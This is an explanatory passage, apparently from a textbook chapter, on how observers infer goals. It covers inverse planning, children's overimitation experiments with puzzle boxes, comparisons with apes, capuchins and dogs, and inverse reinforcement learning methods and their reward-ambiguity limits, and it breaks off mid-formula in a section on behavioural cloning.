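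If random wandering explains the walk better than any goal on the list, the list probably needs another goal. With β = 1, someone heading for either room would walk two steps left and two steps back with a probability of only about 0.01, while someone choosing each step at random would do it with a probability of about 0.06. But the likelihoods show this only after the person has turned back.

Listing every possible goal is rarely practical, because the observer has to simulate a planner for each one. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied a game in which observers guess the word that someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Nine to eleven blocks can spell 150 to 800 English words. Their model proposes only a few words that would complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the player's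 moves. If the blocks spell "ink", the model may propose "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to take the T off again to use the P.

One hundred people played the game, each seeing half of its 16 rounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much each model's guesses overlapped with the players' guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined model did best when it kept only two guesses at a time, with an overlap of 0.35. Checking every word scored 0.31, and completing words without inverse planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The guesses of two halves of the human group overlapped by only 0.44, which left little room for any model to score far above the others.

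The kinds of mistakes people made are more informative. When the moves made some obvious completions implausible, people were considerably more accurate than word completion alone, which suggests they were using inverse planning. But they also held on to wrong words that the first few letters had suggested, as the two-guess model did. An observer who checked the whole dictionary should have avoided those mistakes.

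In this game, a dictionary and some letter statistics are enough to propose goals. Everyday life has no such dictionary, so the researchers planned to use language models trained on web text to learn which subgoals tend to go together. For example, when someone with an unsealed parcel walks to a cupboard, a language model might well help an observer guess that the person is getting tape.

Using a language model to score the goals as well would be riskier, because a goal can sound plausible but explain someone's actions poorly. For example, "pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink" after someone has put the T on top of the P. To rule out "pink", the observer has to count the extra moves that putting the T there would add.

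## Why children copy steps that do nothing

By preschool age, children often copy steps that visibly contribute nothing to the result. Psychologists call this overimitation. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) states that such faithful copying begins between 18 months and three years of age and increases through childhood and into adulthood.

Copying useless steps is puzzling if children reason about goals. A child who knows what the demonstrator wants, and can see which steps produce it, should drop the rest. Either children stop reasoning about goals when they copy useless steps, or they think those steps are part of the demonstrator's goal.

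### An opaque box and a clear one

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. Each watched a person use a metal rod to get a reward out of a box. The person removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed the rod into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier. Then the person opened a door at the front, pushed the rod in and pulled out the reward.

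Nothing done at the top helped. With an opaque box the learners couldn't know that, but with a clear one they could see the rod hit the barrier. Each learner had three tries with one box and then three with the other. The figures are the median percentage of rod insertions that went into the useless hole:

| Learners | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque then clear | 59% | 6% |
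| Chimpanzees, clear then opaque | 0% | 8% |
| Children, opaque then clear | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear then opaque | 75% | 80% |

The chimpanzees largely stopped using the top hole once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box mostly ignored the hole even after switching to the opaque one. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, including when a clear barrier was in the way, so they probably understood why the top hole was useless.

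The chimpanzees' behavior with the opaque box is weaker evidence of imitation. Chimpanzees poke sticks into holes without being shown, so these may have learned only where to poke. However, they tended to open the door the way they had seen it opened, by lifting or sliding it.

The children copied the useless steps whether or not they could see inside. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that the game was to copy her, so in the main study she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and then left the room. They still copied her.

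Children of this age can leave out a useless step, as three-year-olds did in an experiment by Want and Harris (2001) when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator said nothing like this and showed the whole sequence three times before the children first tried it. Horner and Whiten suggested that the children copied the extra steps because the demonstrator seemed to do them on purpose.

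### Copying despite training, haste and warnings

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to talk children out of copying useless steps. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such steps. For example, an experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. He asked which actions he "had to do", and praised children who said the feather was unnecessary.

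He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, using both useful and useless steps. He told the child to get the turtle out in any way they liked, then left the room. Another 62 children had the same training but did not see him open the objects.

Seeing the demonstration multiplied the odds that a child would operate an object's useless part by 147 for the Puzzle Box, 22 for the Cage and 5 for the Dome. Children who had done best in the training copied the useless steps as often as the other children.

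Next, the experimenter told the children that the study was over, pretended to be in a hurry, and asked them to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall reliably with the Cage or the Dome. It did fall with the Puzzle Box, where it had been strongest, but children still operated the useless part about four times as often as those who had never seen the demonstration. The reported ratios imply that about 95 percent of children copied the useless step on the Puzzle Box at first and about half did so in the hurried check, compared with about one in eight who did it without a demonstration.

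The experimenter warned another 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra", and told them to do only what they had to. Lyons and colleagues found no reliable reduction in copying. But each child used just one of two objects, so only about 15 warned children used each object, and the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction.

### Four explanations

A child who watches the person in the corridor may copy the sidestep round the tile for several reasons. The child may think the sidestep helps to deliver the parcel, or may want to be like the person. The child may also have concluded that this is how people are supposed to carry parcels here, or may think the person was trying to make that particular movement.

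Lyons and colleagues favor the first explanation, mistaken causes. Children meet many objects whose workings they can't see, and the researchers think children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as necessary. The best evidence comes from an experiment with an object in two halves. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and took the turtle out of the other. Children copied the useless action much more often when a connector joined the halves than when there was a gap between them. With the gap, they did it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Even young infants expect that one object must touch another to move it, so the gap would have made the action hard to mistake for a cause. If children were copying from a general urge to copy, they should have copied the action as often with the gap as without it.

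But children also copy useless steps after learning to do the task without them. Speidel and colleagues (2020) showed preschoolers a video of an efficient two-step way to open a puzzle box, which the children copied. After a second video showed a four-step version, the children added the irrelevant actions. A mistaken belief that those actions helped open the box can't easily explain this, unless the second video made the children doubt what they had just done. In other experiments, though, experience with a task or an efficient demonstration beforehand made children more likely to leave out useless steps.

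The second explanation is affiliation: children copy to build or keep a bond with the demonstrator. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) found that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, but preferred to copy the kind one once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. This suggests that social motives matter most when children realize that copying is optional.

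Affiliation can't be the whole explanation, because people also copy strangers who aren't paying them any attention. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a researcher posing as another visitor opened it using both useful and useless steps. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched then copied every useless step, although nobody had instructed them or told them they were in an experiment.

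The third explanation is that children take the steps as a norm, a rule about the proper way to do something. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) tested this by having a puppet leave out the useless step after an adult had demonstrated it. Preschoolers protested, and they copied and protested more when the adult had introduced the sequence as an activity with its own name than as a way of getting a result. Children who only wanted the adult's approval would have little reason to correct a puppet. Children might correct it if they thought the step helped cause the result, but then the way the adult introduced the sequence shouldn't have made much difference.

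The fourth explanation is that children take the movement itself to be the goal. The infants who copied a toy mouse's hop when there was no house for it to enter may have reasoned this way. Schachner and Carey (2013) found that adults make the same kind of inference when movements are clearly intentional but are not an efficient way to achieve anything else. They proposed that this could explain overimitation, but they tested how adults interpret actions, not whether children copy them. The exact movement cannot have been the goal for most of the children who used Lyons's Cage, because when the adult turned it by an awkward handle, 78 percent of those who copied the useless turn found an easier way to make it.

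In the last two explanations, the child infers that the goal is to open the box properly or to perform a certain series of movements. Leaving out the tap would then mean failing at part of the task. Overimitation would be a kind of goal emulation in which the goal includes more than the reward, and a researcher who assumes that the turtle is the only goal would mistake it for blind copying.

The explanations are compatible, and the same child might copy for different reasons at different times. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies in *'Over-imitation'* and concluded that the behavior varies with the task, the actions and the setting.

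### Weighing the steps against the demonstrator

Children can also have good reason to copy a step they aren't sure about. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, used Bayes' rule to work out which steps a child should copy after several demonstrations. In one of their experiments, an adult performed five sequences of three actions on a toy, and some of them were followed by music:

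| Sequence | Music |
|---|---|
| squish, pull, shake | yes |
| squish, flip, shake | no |
| flip, pull, shake | yes |
| squish, another action, shake | no |
| another action, pull, shake | yes |

"Another action" was the same action both times. In the model, the possible causes are each full sequence, its last two actions, and its last action. Shaking alone can't be enough, because both failures ended with a shake. Pulling and then shaking might be enough, since that pair occurred in every success and in neither failure. But the adult always did something else first, so the three successful sequences could each be a separate cause.

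Before any demonstration, the model gives each possible cause a probability that depends on its length:

P(cause) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × exp(−b × (number of actions − 2)))

A small p means the child expects few ways of making the music play. A positive b favors longer sequences, because the child expects adults not to waste actions. The values p = 0.1 and b = 1.4 best fitted the children's behavior. They give a three-action sequence a probability of 0.31, a pair 0.10 and a single action 0.03.

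The model then discards every explanation that conflicts with a demonstration. Calculating the probabilities of those that remain gives:

| What makes the music play | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only pull, shake | 0.26 |
| Pull, shake, and also one or more full sequences | 0.53 |
| Only the three full sequences | 0.21 |

Finally, the model picks an explanation according to these probabilities and performs a randomly chosen sequence from that explanation. It performs the pair alone 49 percent of the time and a full sequence 51 percent of the time. The split is nearly even because here the preference for few causes favors the pair about as strongly as the expectation that adults don't waste actions favors the full sequences.

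All of this assumes a demonstrator who doesn't know how the toy works. A second version assumes a knowledgeable teacher, as in Ho and colleagues' model. A teacher who knew that pulling and shaking were enough could have shown only those two actions. She showed three every time, which suggests that all three matter.

Buchsbaum and colleagues tested these predictions with four groups of 27 preschoolers. The adult either said she didn't know how the toy worked or said she would show the child how it worked:

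| Demonstrations | Adult | Full sequence | Pair only | Last action only | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full sequence always works, others fail | doesn't know | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The five sequences above | doesn't know | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| The same actions, but music every time | doesn't know | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| The five sequences above | knows | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children performed the pair by itself, which they had never seen anyone do. None did so after watching an adult who knew the toy perform the same actions. The researchers chose the model's two settings to fit the first three groups and kept them for the fourth, where the model's predictions correlated with the children's behavior at 0.99. There were only a few types of response to predict, and nearly half of the fourth group did something classed as "other", so the correlation is less impressive than it may seem.

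Under the model, copying makes sense when the learner can't see how something works. The toy gave no clue to its workings, and the experimenter secretly triggered the music. Hoehl and colleagues' definition excludes this kind of copying from overimitation, because the learner must be able to perceive that a step is unnecessary. The same explanation would cover copying with a clear box only if a child's trust in the adult outweighed what the child could see.

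### Apes, monkeys and dogs

No study has convincingly shown that apes overimitate in this strict sense, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023), a review of research on what makes human social learning distinctive. One possible reason is that apes don't interpret a demonstration as teaching.

Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025), in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, tested a similar idea with 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys. A demonstrator performed two actions and a reward followed. The researchers varied how plausible it was that each action had helped, and how intentional and communicative the demonstrator seemed. They compared both species' behaviour with Bayesian models built on different assumptions about people and objects.

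Both factors affected what the monkeys and the children copied. Judging by the models, only the children took the demonstrator's signals to mean that she was teaching. The researchers write cautiously in a preprint that children "may be unique" in this respect. The teaching model requires a learner to ask why the demonstrator chose those actions. If the researchers are right, a monkey can respond to a person's signals without asking this.

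Dogs do sometimes copy useless actions. In *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, Mackie and Huber (2024) tested 81 of them. A dog's caregiver crawled into a low box, nudged the lid off a bucket with their nose to reveal a ball, then crawled into the box again. Stepping into the box did nothing. Before watching this, some of the dogs had already opened the bucket and stepped into the boxes themselves. The percentages show how often a dog at least approached the useless box:

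| Dogs | Before getting the ball | After getting the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration only | 59% | 18% |
| Earlier experience and demonstration | 47% | 30% |
| Neither | 36% | 7% |

Experience affected when the dogs went to the box more than how often they went. Mackie and Huber concluded that inexperienced dogs may have mistaken the box for part of the task, while experienced dogs copied for a social reason after they had the ball. *Watched or not* (2024) notes that dogs in earlier studies also copied their caregiver more than a stranger.

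Two things make the social explanation less certain. First, the dogs with neither experience nor a demonstration got the ball in only 51 of 112 trials, so they had fewer chances to visit the box afterward. When they did get it, they went to the box about 16 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the experienced dogs. Second, people had coaxed the experienced dogs into the boxes earlier in the session. No group had that experience without the demonstration, so the later visits may partly reflect the coaxing.

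### Problems with the puzzle box

Most studies of overimitation use a puzzle box. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) argue in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* that this limits the conclusions the studies can support. Opening a puzzle box has a visible result, usually a prize, but many rituals, such as baking bread to welcome the spirits of ancestors, do not. Puzzle-box studies are therefore weak evidence for the claim that children learn rituals through overimitation.

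Scoring is another problem, because researchers often record only whether a child performed the useless action. A child who taps the box once gets the same score as one who taps it three times, as the adult did, and the order of the steps may not count either. This scoring doesn't distinguish a child who copies the movement from one who achieves the same intermediate effect in another way. That makes it hard to choose between the four explanations, because a child who takes the exact movement as the goal should copy it more precisely than one who mistakes it for a cause. The objection applies less to the two best-known experiments, since Horner and Whiten counted rod insertions and Lyons and colleagues also recorded how children operated each part.

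Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies counted different actions as copying. The dogs could score for walking up to the box, while the children in Horner and Whiten's study had to put a rod in a hole. Those figures alone don't show how much more children overimitate than dogs.

Prompts and prizes may influence children too. Children ask questions during these tasks, and experimenters often answer with a stock phrase such as "do it however you want". Marin and colleagues note that papers seldom report what else children say or how the experimenter responds. A child who badly wants the prize may add a useless step because it takes only a few seconds and might help. That child is copying out of caution, not because of a false belief about causes or a wish to please.

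In experiments, the demonstrator is usually an unfamiliar adult, whereas children spend most of their lives around people they know. Bach and Pauen (2026) compared how 4- to 7-year-olds copy parents at home with how they copy experimenters in a laboratory. Marin and colleagues describe mixed findings from studies that vary the demonstrator. Children copied familiar people more in some studies, and strangers or nonhuman demonstrators more in others.

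Comparisons between cultures have the same weakness. In *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, Berl and Hewlett (2015) gave a reward-retrieval task to Aka hunter-gatherers and neighboring Ngandu farmers in the Central African Republic. According to the review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, Aka children aged four to seven overimitated far less than Ngandu children, though both groups copied the useless steps more often than not. Other studies found no difference in overimitation between San or Aboriginal Australian children and children in Brisbane. All these studies used puzzle boxes, so the low Aka rate could reflect how those children learn or how they responded to an unfamiliar box and a stranger.

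None of these problems casts much doubt on the basic finding that children copy steps they could see were useless. The zoo study found such copying in people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The critique casts more doubt on claims about why children copy these steps, how precisely they copy and how much they would copy at home.

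## Inferring a reward function, and why many fit the same demonstrations

A child who copies a useless tap may have decided that the tap is part of the goal. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner must similarly work out which parts of the demonstrated behavior are rewarded. It does this by inferring a numerical reward function from demonstrations that don't include rewards.

Inverse planning usually compares goals from a list. Inverse reinforcement learning searches a much larger space, because a reward function can give any score to any state or action. The learner also tends to act on the reward it infers, so errors in that reward carry over into its behavior.

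### Guess, plan, compare, adjust

Most methods repeat four steps:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Work out what behavior would maximize it, by planning or by reinforcement learning.
3. Compare that behavior with the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the reward function to bring the two closer, then return to step 2.

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed using features to make the comparison. A feature is a measurable property of a state or action, such as whether the parcel is in the left room or whether a foot is on the tile. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner has to find the weights. A feature count is the total of one feature over a walk, averaged over many walks.

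*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes this method as minimizing the distance between the learner's feature counts and the demonstrator's. If the counts match exactly, the learner earns as much reward as the demonstrator under any set of weights, so it can do well without knowing the right ones. But this works only if the features include everything that matters. If the tile isn't a feature, for example, a learner can match every count and still step on it.

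Many different behaviors can produce the same feature counts. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one that is as random as possible while still matching them. This is the maximum-entropy method, entropy being a measure of randomness. When actions have predictable results, it gives

P(walk) ∝ exp(total reward of the walk)

This is the noisily rational model applied to whole walks instead of single steps. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrated walks most probable. To improve a weight, it moves in the direction of the gradient, which has a simple form:

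gradient = demonstrator's feature count − learner's feature count

A behavior's weight in the reward function goes up if the demonstrator does it more often than the learner, and down if the demonstrator does it less often. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) derives a general version of this update that also works when the reward function is a neural network.

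Suppose a person in the middle of the corridor delivers nine parcels to the left room and one to the right. The walks are equally long, so the only feature needed is whether the parcel ends up on the left. The learner starts with a weight of 0 and changes it by twice the gradient each round:

| Round | Weight on the left room | Learner's share of left deliveries | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
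| 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Limit | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0 |

If all ten parcels had gone left, the learner's share could never quite reach 1, so the weight would keep growing. Practical methods therefore penalize extreme or overly complicated rewards with a term called a regularizer.

### Matching behavior without keeping a goal

Step 2 takes a lot of computation because the learner has to solve a reinforcement-learning problem for every new guess. Ho and Ermon asked why a learner that only needs to imitate should infer a reward at all.

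"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proved that inverse reinforcement learning without a regularizer, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, produces a policy with the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator's. An occupancy measure records how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. A learner can therefore try to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure directly.

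In generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, a neural network called the discriminator estimates whether each pair of a state and an action came from the demonstrator or the learner. The learner practices in the environment and gets a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The discriminator and the learner train in turns. Ho and Ermon took the idea from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images in a similar way.

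"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, humanoid walking, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behavioral cloning never passed 60 percent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on an arm-reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as reinforcement learning with the true reward.

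A successful run of GAIL produces a good policy but no usable goal. Once the learner behaves like the demonstrator, the discriminator can't distinguish between them. As Fu and colleagues point out, it then outputs 0.5 for every state and action, and a constant score can't guide a learner toward one action over another. The discriminator was useful earlier in training only because the learner still differed from the demonstrator.

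In the corridor, a trained GAIL learner carries parcels left. If builders then block the corridor and open a longer way round, the learner still tends to step left and has no score it could use to choose the new route.

### Two rewards for the same button

Optimizing an inferred reward again after the environment changes is useful only if that reward is right, but many wrong rewards fit the same behavior.

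The simplest wrong reward function gives every state and action the same reward, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one. Ng and Russell avoided this answer by choosing the reward function that best separated the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. But under other wrong reward functions, only the demonstrated actions are optimal.

Suppose a cart carries the parcel between the corridor and the left room. These two places are the only states. A green button sends the cart to the room, or keeps it there if it has already arrived. A red button does the same for the corridor. The demonstrator presses green every turn.

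One possible reward gives 1 point for each turn that the cart starts in the room. Another gives 0.9 points for each press of green, wherever the cart is. Both make it best to press green every time.

The second reward comes from the first through potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analyzed in 1999. Shaping adds a bonus to the reward for each move:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

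Here Φ (phi), the potential, can be any function that assigns each state a number. A reward one turn later counts γ (gamma, the discount factor) times as much as the same reward now. An agent gains a bonus for moving to a state with high potential but loses it later. The discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(starting state) whatever the agent does, so they can't change which policy is best.

For the cart, let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 1 in the room and 0 in the corridor:

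| Cart starts in | Button | Cart goes to | Points for the room | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Green | Room | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Corridor | Red | Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room | Green | Room | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Room | Red | Corridor | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The total is 0.9 for green and 0 for red in both places, so it is the same as a reward for pressing green.

Suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that red sends the cart to the room. A learner with the first reward plans again and presses red. A learner with the second reward keeps pressing green and collects 0.9 points a turn while the parcel sits in the corridor. The original demonstrations fit both rewards equally well.

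Shaping becomes a problem when the learner attaches the bonus to the button, because the score then includes an assumption about what the button does. If the learner instead recalculated the bonus from where the cart actually went, its best policy would still be correct under the new wiring.

### Whether the rewards work after a change

Fu and colleagues tried to keep the two parts separate. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), also trains a discriminator, but builds it from a reward term and a shaping term. To use the reward elsewhere, they discarded the shaping term. They also made the reward term independent of the action, which would rule out points for pressing green.

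They proved that this recovers the true reward, apart from an added constant, if that reward depends only on the state and the environment is predictable and meets a technical condition. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same kind of guarantee for such rewards. If a person cares how the parcel travels as well as where it ends up, their reward may not depend only on the state.

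Fu and colleagues then tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze after a wall had moved. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. A reward that could depend on actions encouraged the learner to take the old path, which the wall now blocked.

In the second, a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forward lost the use of its two front legs. With the inferred state-only reward, it learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130 on average, compared with −59 for a policy transferred from GAIL. An ant trained on the true reward scored 316, so training on the inferred reward achieved only part of the possible score.

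Leaving actions out of the reward helped the ant adapt, but it can make imitation worse when there is no change to adapt to. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the version that could use actions scored 1,840.

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a different kind of change, moving the starting points and goals but keeping the environment's physics the same. In one task, a point had to reach the center of a square, and four demonstrations approached it from different directions. AIRL learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. This reward worked for imitating the demonstrations, but a learner that started between the arms of the X got little guidance from it.

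Szot and colleagues attributed the problem to the maximum-entropy objective. This objective raises the reward where the demonstrator went and lowers it where the learner goes instead, so the learned reward can distinguish the demonstrator from the learner without measuring progress toward the goal.

Their own method, BC-IRL, evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. The learner updates its policy with a reinforcement-learning step using the current reward, then compares its actions with the demonstrator's. It calculates how a small change in the reward would have changed that step, and adjusts the reward to bring the actions closer. Despite its name, BC-IRL uses the cloning error, the difference between the two sets of actions, only to change the reward, and the policy still learns by reinforcement learning. In the square, BC-IRL produced a reward that rose steadily toward the center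 from every direction.

They also tested a simulated robot arm. The researchers gave it 100 demonstrations of reaching for points inside a cube with sides of 0.2 meters, then tested it on points in larger cubes:

| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Cloned policy | GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% | 37% |

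Rewards clearly transferred better than policies to the middle cube. In the largest cube, the AIRL reward was no better than reusing a cloned policy. The comparison gives rewards an advantage, however, because the researchers used each reward to train a new policy on the new goals, while the cloned and GAIL policies got no further training.

The X-shaped reward was also partly right. It was high at the center, where all the demonstrations ended, and a learner with three times as much training eventually got there. Its main fault was that it provided too little guidance along the way. With the green button, by contrast, more training would only make the learner press green more reliably.

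*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how AIRL's rewards work with different reinforcement-learning algorithms and proposes a hybrid method for transferring rewards.

### Watching the demonstrator somewhere else

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out how much about the reward function remains unknown after unlimited observation. They assumed a noisily rational demonstrator, whose occasional mistakes reveal how much better one action is than another. Under this assumption, a constant reward fits only a demonstrator who acts completely at random.

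Even so, one value stays free for every state. The cart's reward has four values, one for each combination of place and button. The demonstrations provide only two independent numbers, the probabilities of pressing green in the corridor and in the room, so two values remain free. One raises or lowers every score by the same amount, which makes no difference. The other sets the potential of the room relative to the corridor, which determines what the learner does after the electrician's visit.

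Demonstrations in a second environment can reveal which goal the person has. If the person switches to red after the wires are swapped, that suggests they want the parcel in the room, while if they keep pressing green, that suggests they are interested in the button. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, and the cart's two wirings are different enough. The second set of demonstrations can come from another person with the same reward function, a setting that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies.

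Even with the same wiring, a different discount factor can make the two reward functions lead to different behavior, as it does for the cart. Someone who cares only about the current turn would still press green if pressing it earns the points. If the points are for the cart being in the room, they arrive on the next turn, so that person would have no reason to prefer either button.

A deadline can help in the same way. Suppose the person has two presses left, and where the cart ends up earns no points. Someone who values the room should prefer green on the first press and be indifferent on the last, while someone who values the button should prefer green on both. Cao and colleagues show that a fixed deadline can make it possible to identify a reward that stays the same over time, as long as the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

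Some second environments don't help identify the reward. For example, painting the corridor blue doesn't change where the buttons send the cart, so the same ambiguity remains. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general case. The reward stays ambiguous if adding one shaping bonus in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

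These results assume that the learner knows the probability of every action in every state, including rare mistakes. In practice, it has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of demonstrations. When two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimates can lead to large errors in the reward. A useful second environment therefore has to change the consequences of actions a lot, and the demonstrator has to be willing to work in it.

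### When the learner is wrong about the demonstrator

Cao and colleagues also assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. Without that knowledge, even an unlimited number of environments isn't enough.

Suppose the person presses green with the original wiring and red after the swap. The obvious explanation is that the person wants the parcel in the room and plans well. Another is that the person wants to keep the parcel out of the room and always picks the worst available action. Both explanations predict the same behavior in every possible building.

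*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone can't uniquely separate a reward from the planning method that pursues it, and shows that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. In the cart example, the perverse explanation is hardly more complicated than the obvious one, since it only reverses the reward and the planner. But a learner that acted on the reversed reward would do exactly what the person didn't want.

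They concluded that the learner needs some "normative" assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. The three-year-olds who left out a step after the demonstrator said "Oops" may have relied on one, since treating the word as a sign of a mistake requires an assumption about people.

A modest assumption about rationality rules out the explanation that people always choose the worst action, which nobody seriously believes, but it doesn't rule out ordinary mistakes. People forget things, follow habits and fail to plan ahead, and a learner that expects good planning may mistake the results for preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models of behavior are wrong in most applications.

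Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyzed how much such errors matter. Their analysis covers the common assumptions that people behave optimally, are noisily rational, or maximize entropy along with reward. It suggests that even a very slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

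This can happen in the corridor. Suppose delivering to the left room is worth 4 points more to the person than delivering to the right. The person is badly distracted, with a β of 0.01, and so goes left only 51 percent of the time. Suppose the person also has a small habit of turning right, which reduces this to 49 percent. A learner that is given the correct β but does not account for the habit infers that the right room is worth 4 points more. When it optimizes this reward, it takes every parcel to the wrong room.

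The same habit would do little harm if the person were paying attention. With β at 1, the person would go left about 98 percent of the time without the habit and 96 percent with it. The learner would still infer that the left room was worth about 3.2 points more. Small errors in the model are most dangerous when the behavior gives little evidence about the goal.

A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If the right door was locked, walking left isn't evidence that the demonstrator prefers the left room. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such mistakes in 2021.

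Researchers have tried adding known human biases to the model by hand, but this covers only the biases they think of. They have also tried learning the model from data, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the learner has to infer the reward and the planning method together. To do that, it needs extra information, such as examples labeled with what the person wanted.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

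A learner that can't get more information must still choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide the existing approaches into three groups. Some methods pick any reward that fits, though it may not be the right one. Some choose the policy whose largest possible loss under any compatible reward is smallest, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. Others choose the policy that does best on average across the compatible rewards.

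Averaging rewards requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating every score between −1 and 1 as equally likely favors some demonstrator policies over others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They instead define a set of rewards in which every policy of the relevant kind has an equal share. The learner then plans with the reward centroid, their term for the average of the rewards in this set that fit the demonstrations.

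The centroid has a simple formula. For a demonstrator who acts optimally and always takes the same action in a given state, it gives 1 point for the demonstrated action in each state the demonstrator visited and 0 for any other action there. For a demonstrator who maximizes entropy along with reward, each action's score is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. The learner can estimate both directly from the demonstrations, without running the usual loop.

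For the cart, the centroid of the compatible rewards gives 1 point for pressing green and 0 for pressing red. Apart from scale, this is the earlier button reward. A learner that uses this average keeps pressing green after the electrician swaps the wires, and leaves the parcel in the corridor.

Lazzati and Metelli saw a similar result in their simulations. A demonstrator moved right across a 10-by-10 grid for a few steps and then stopped. In the new grid, the left arrow moved the agent right and the right arrow moved it left. The policy from the averaged reward closely resembled one designed to repeat the demonstrator's state-action pairs as often as possible. They present the method as a reasonable compromise when there is no other information. It still has one advantage over behavioral cloning, because a learner with a reward can plan around new obstacles and head back toward the states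 it saw in the demonstrations.

It can't infer that the demonstrator cared about the parcel and not the button. The state-only version of AIRL would handle the new wiring better, but only because its designers assumed that reward doesn't depend on actions.

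## How behavioral cloning works and how its errors grow

Behavioral cloning fits a policy directly to the demonstrated actions, without a reward function, so the learner doesn't have to plan, practice in the environment or know what the demonstrator wanted.

### What the training minimizes

The simplest way to score a policy is to count how often its action differs from the demonstrator's. In practice, most programs use the log loss. For n demonstrations of H steps each, it is

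log loss = sum over all n × H steps of log(1 / π(demonstrated action | state))

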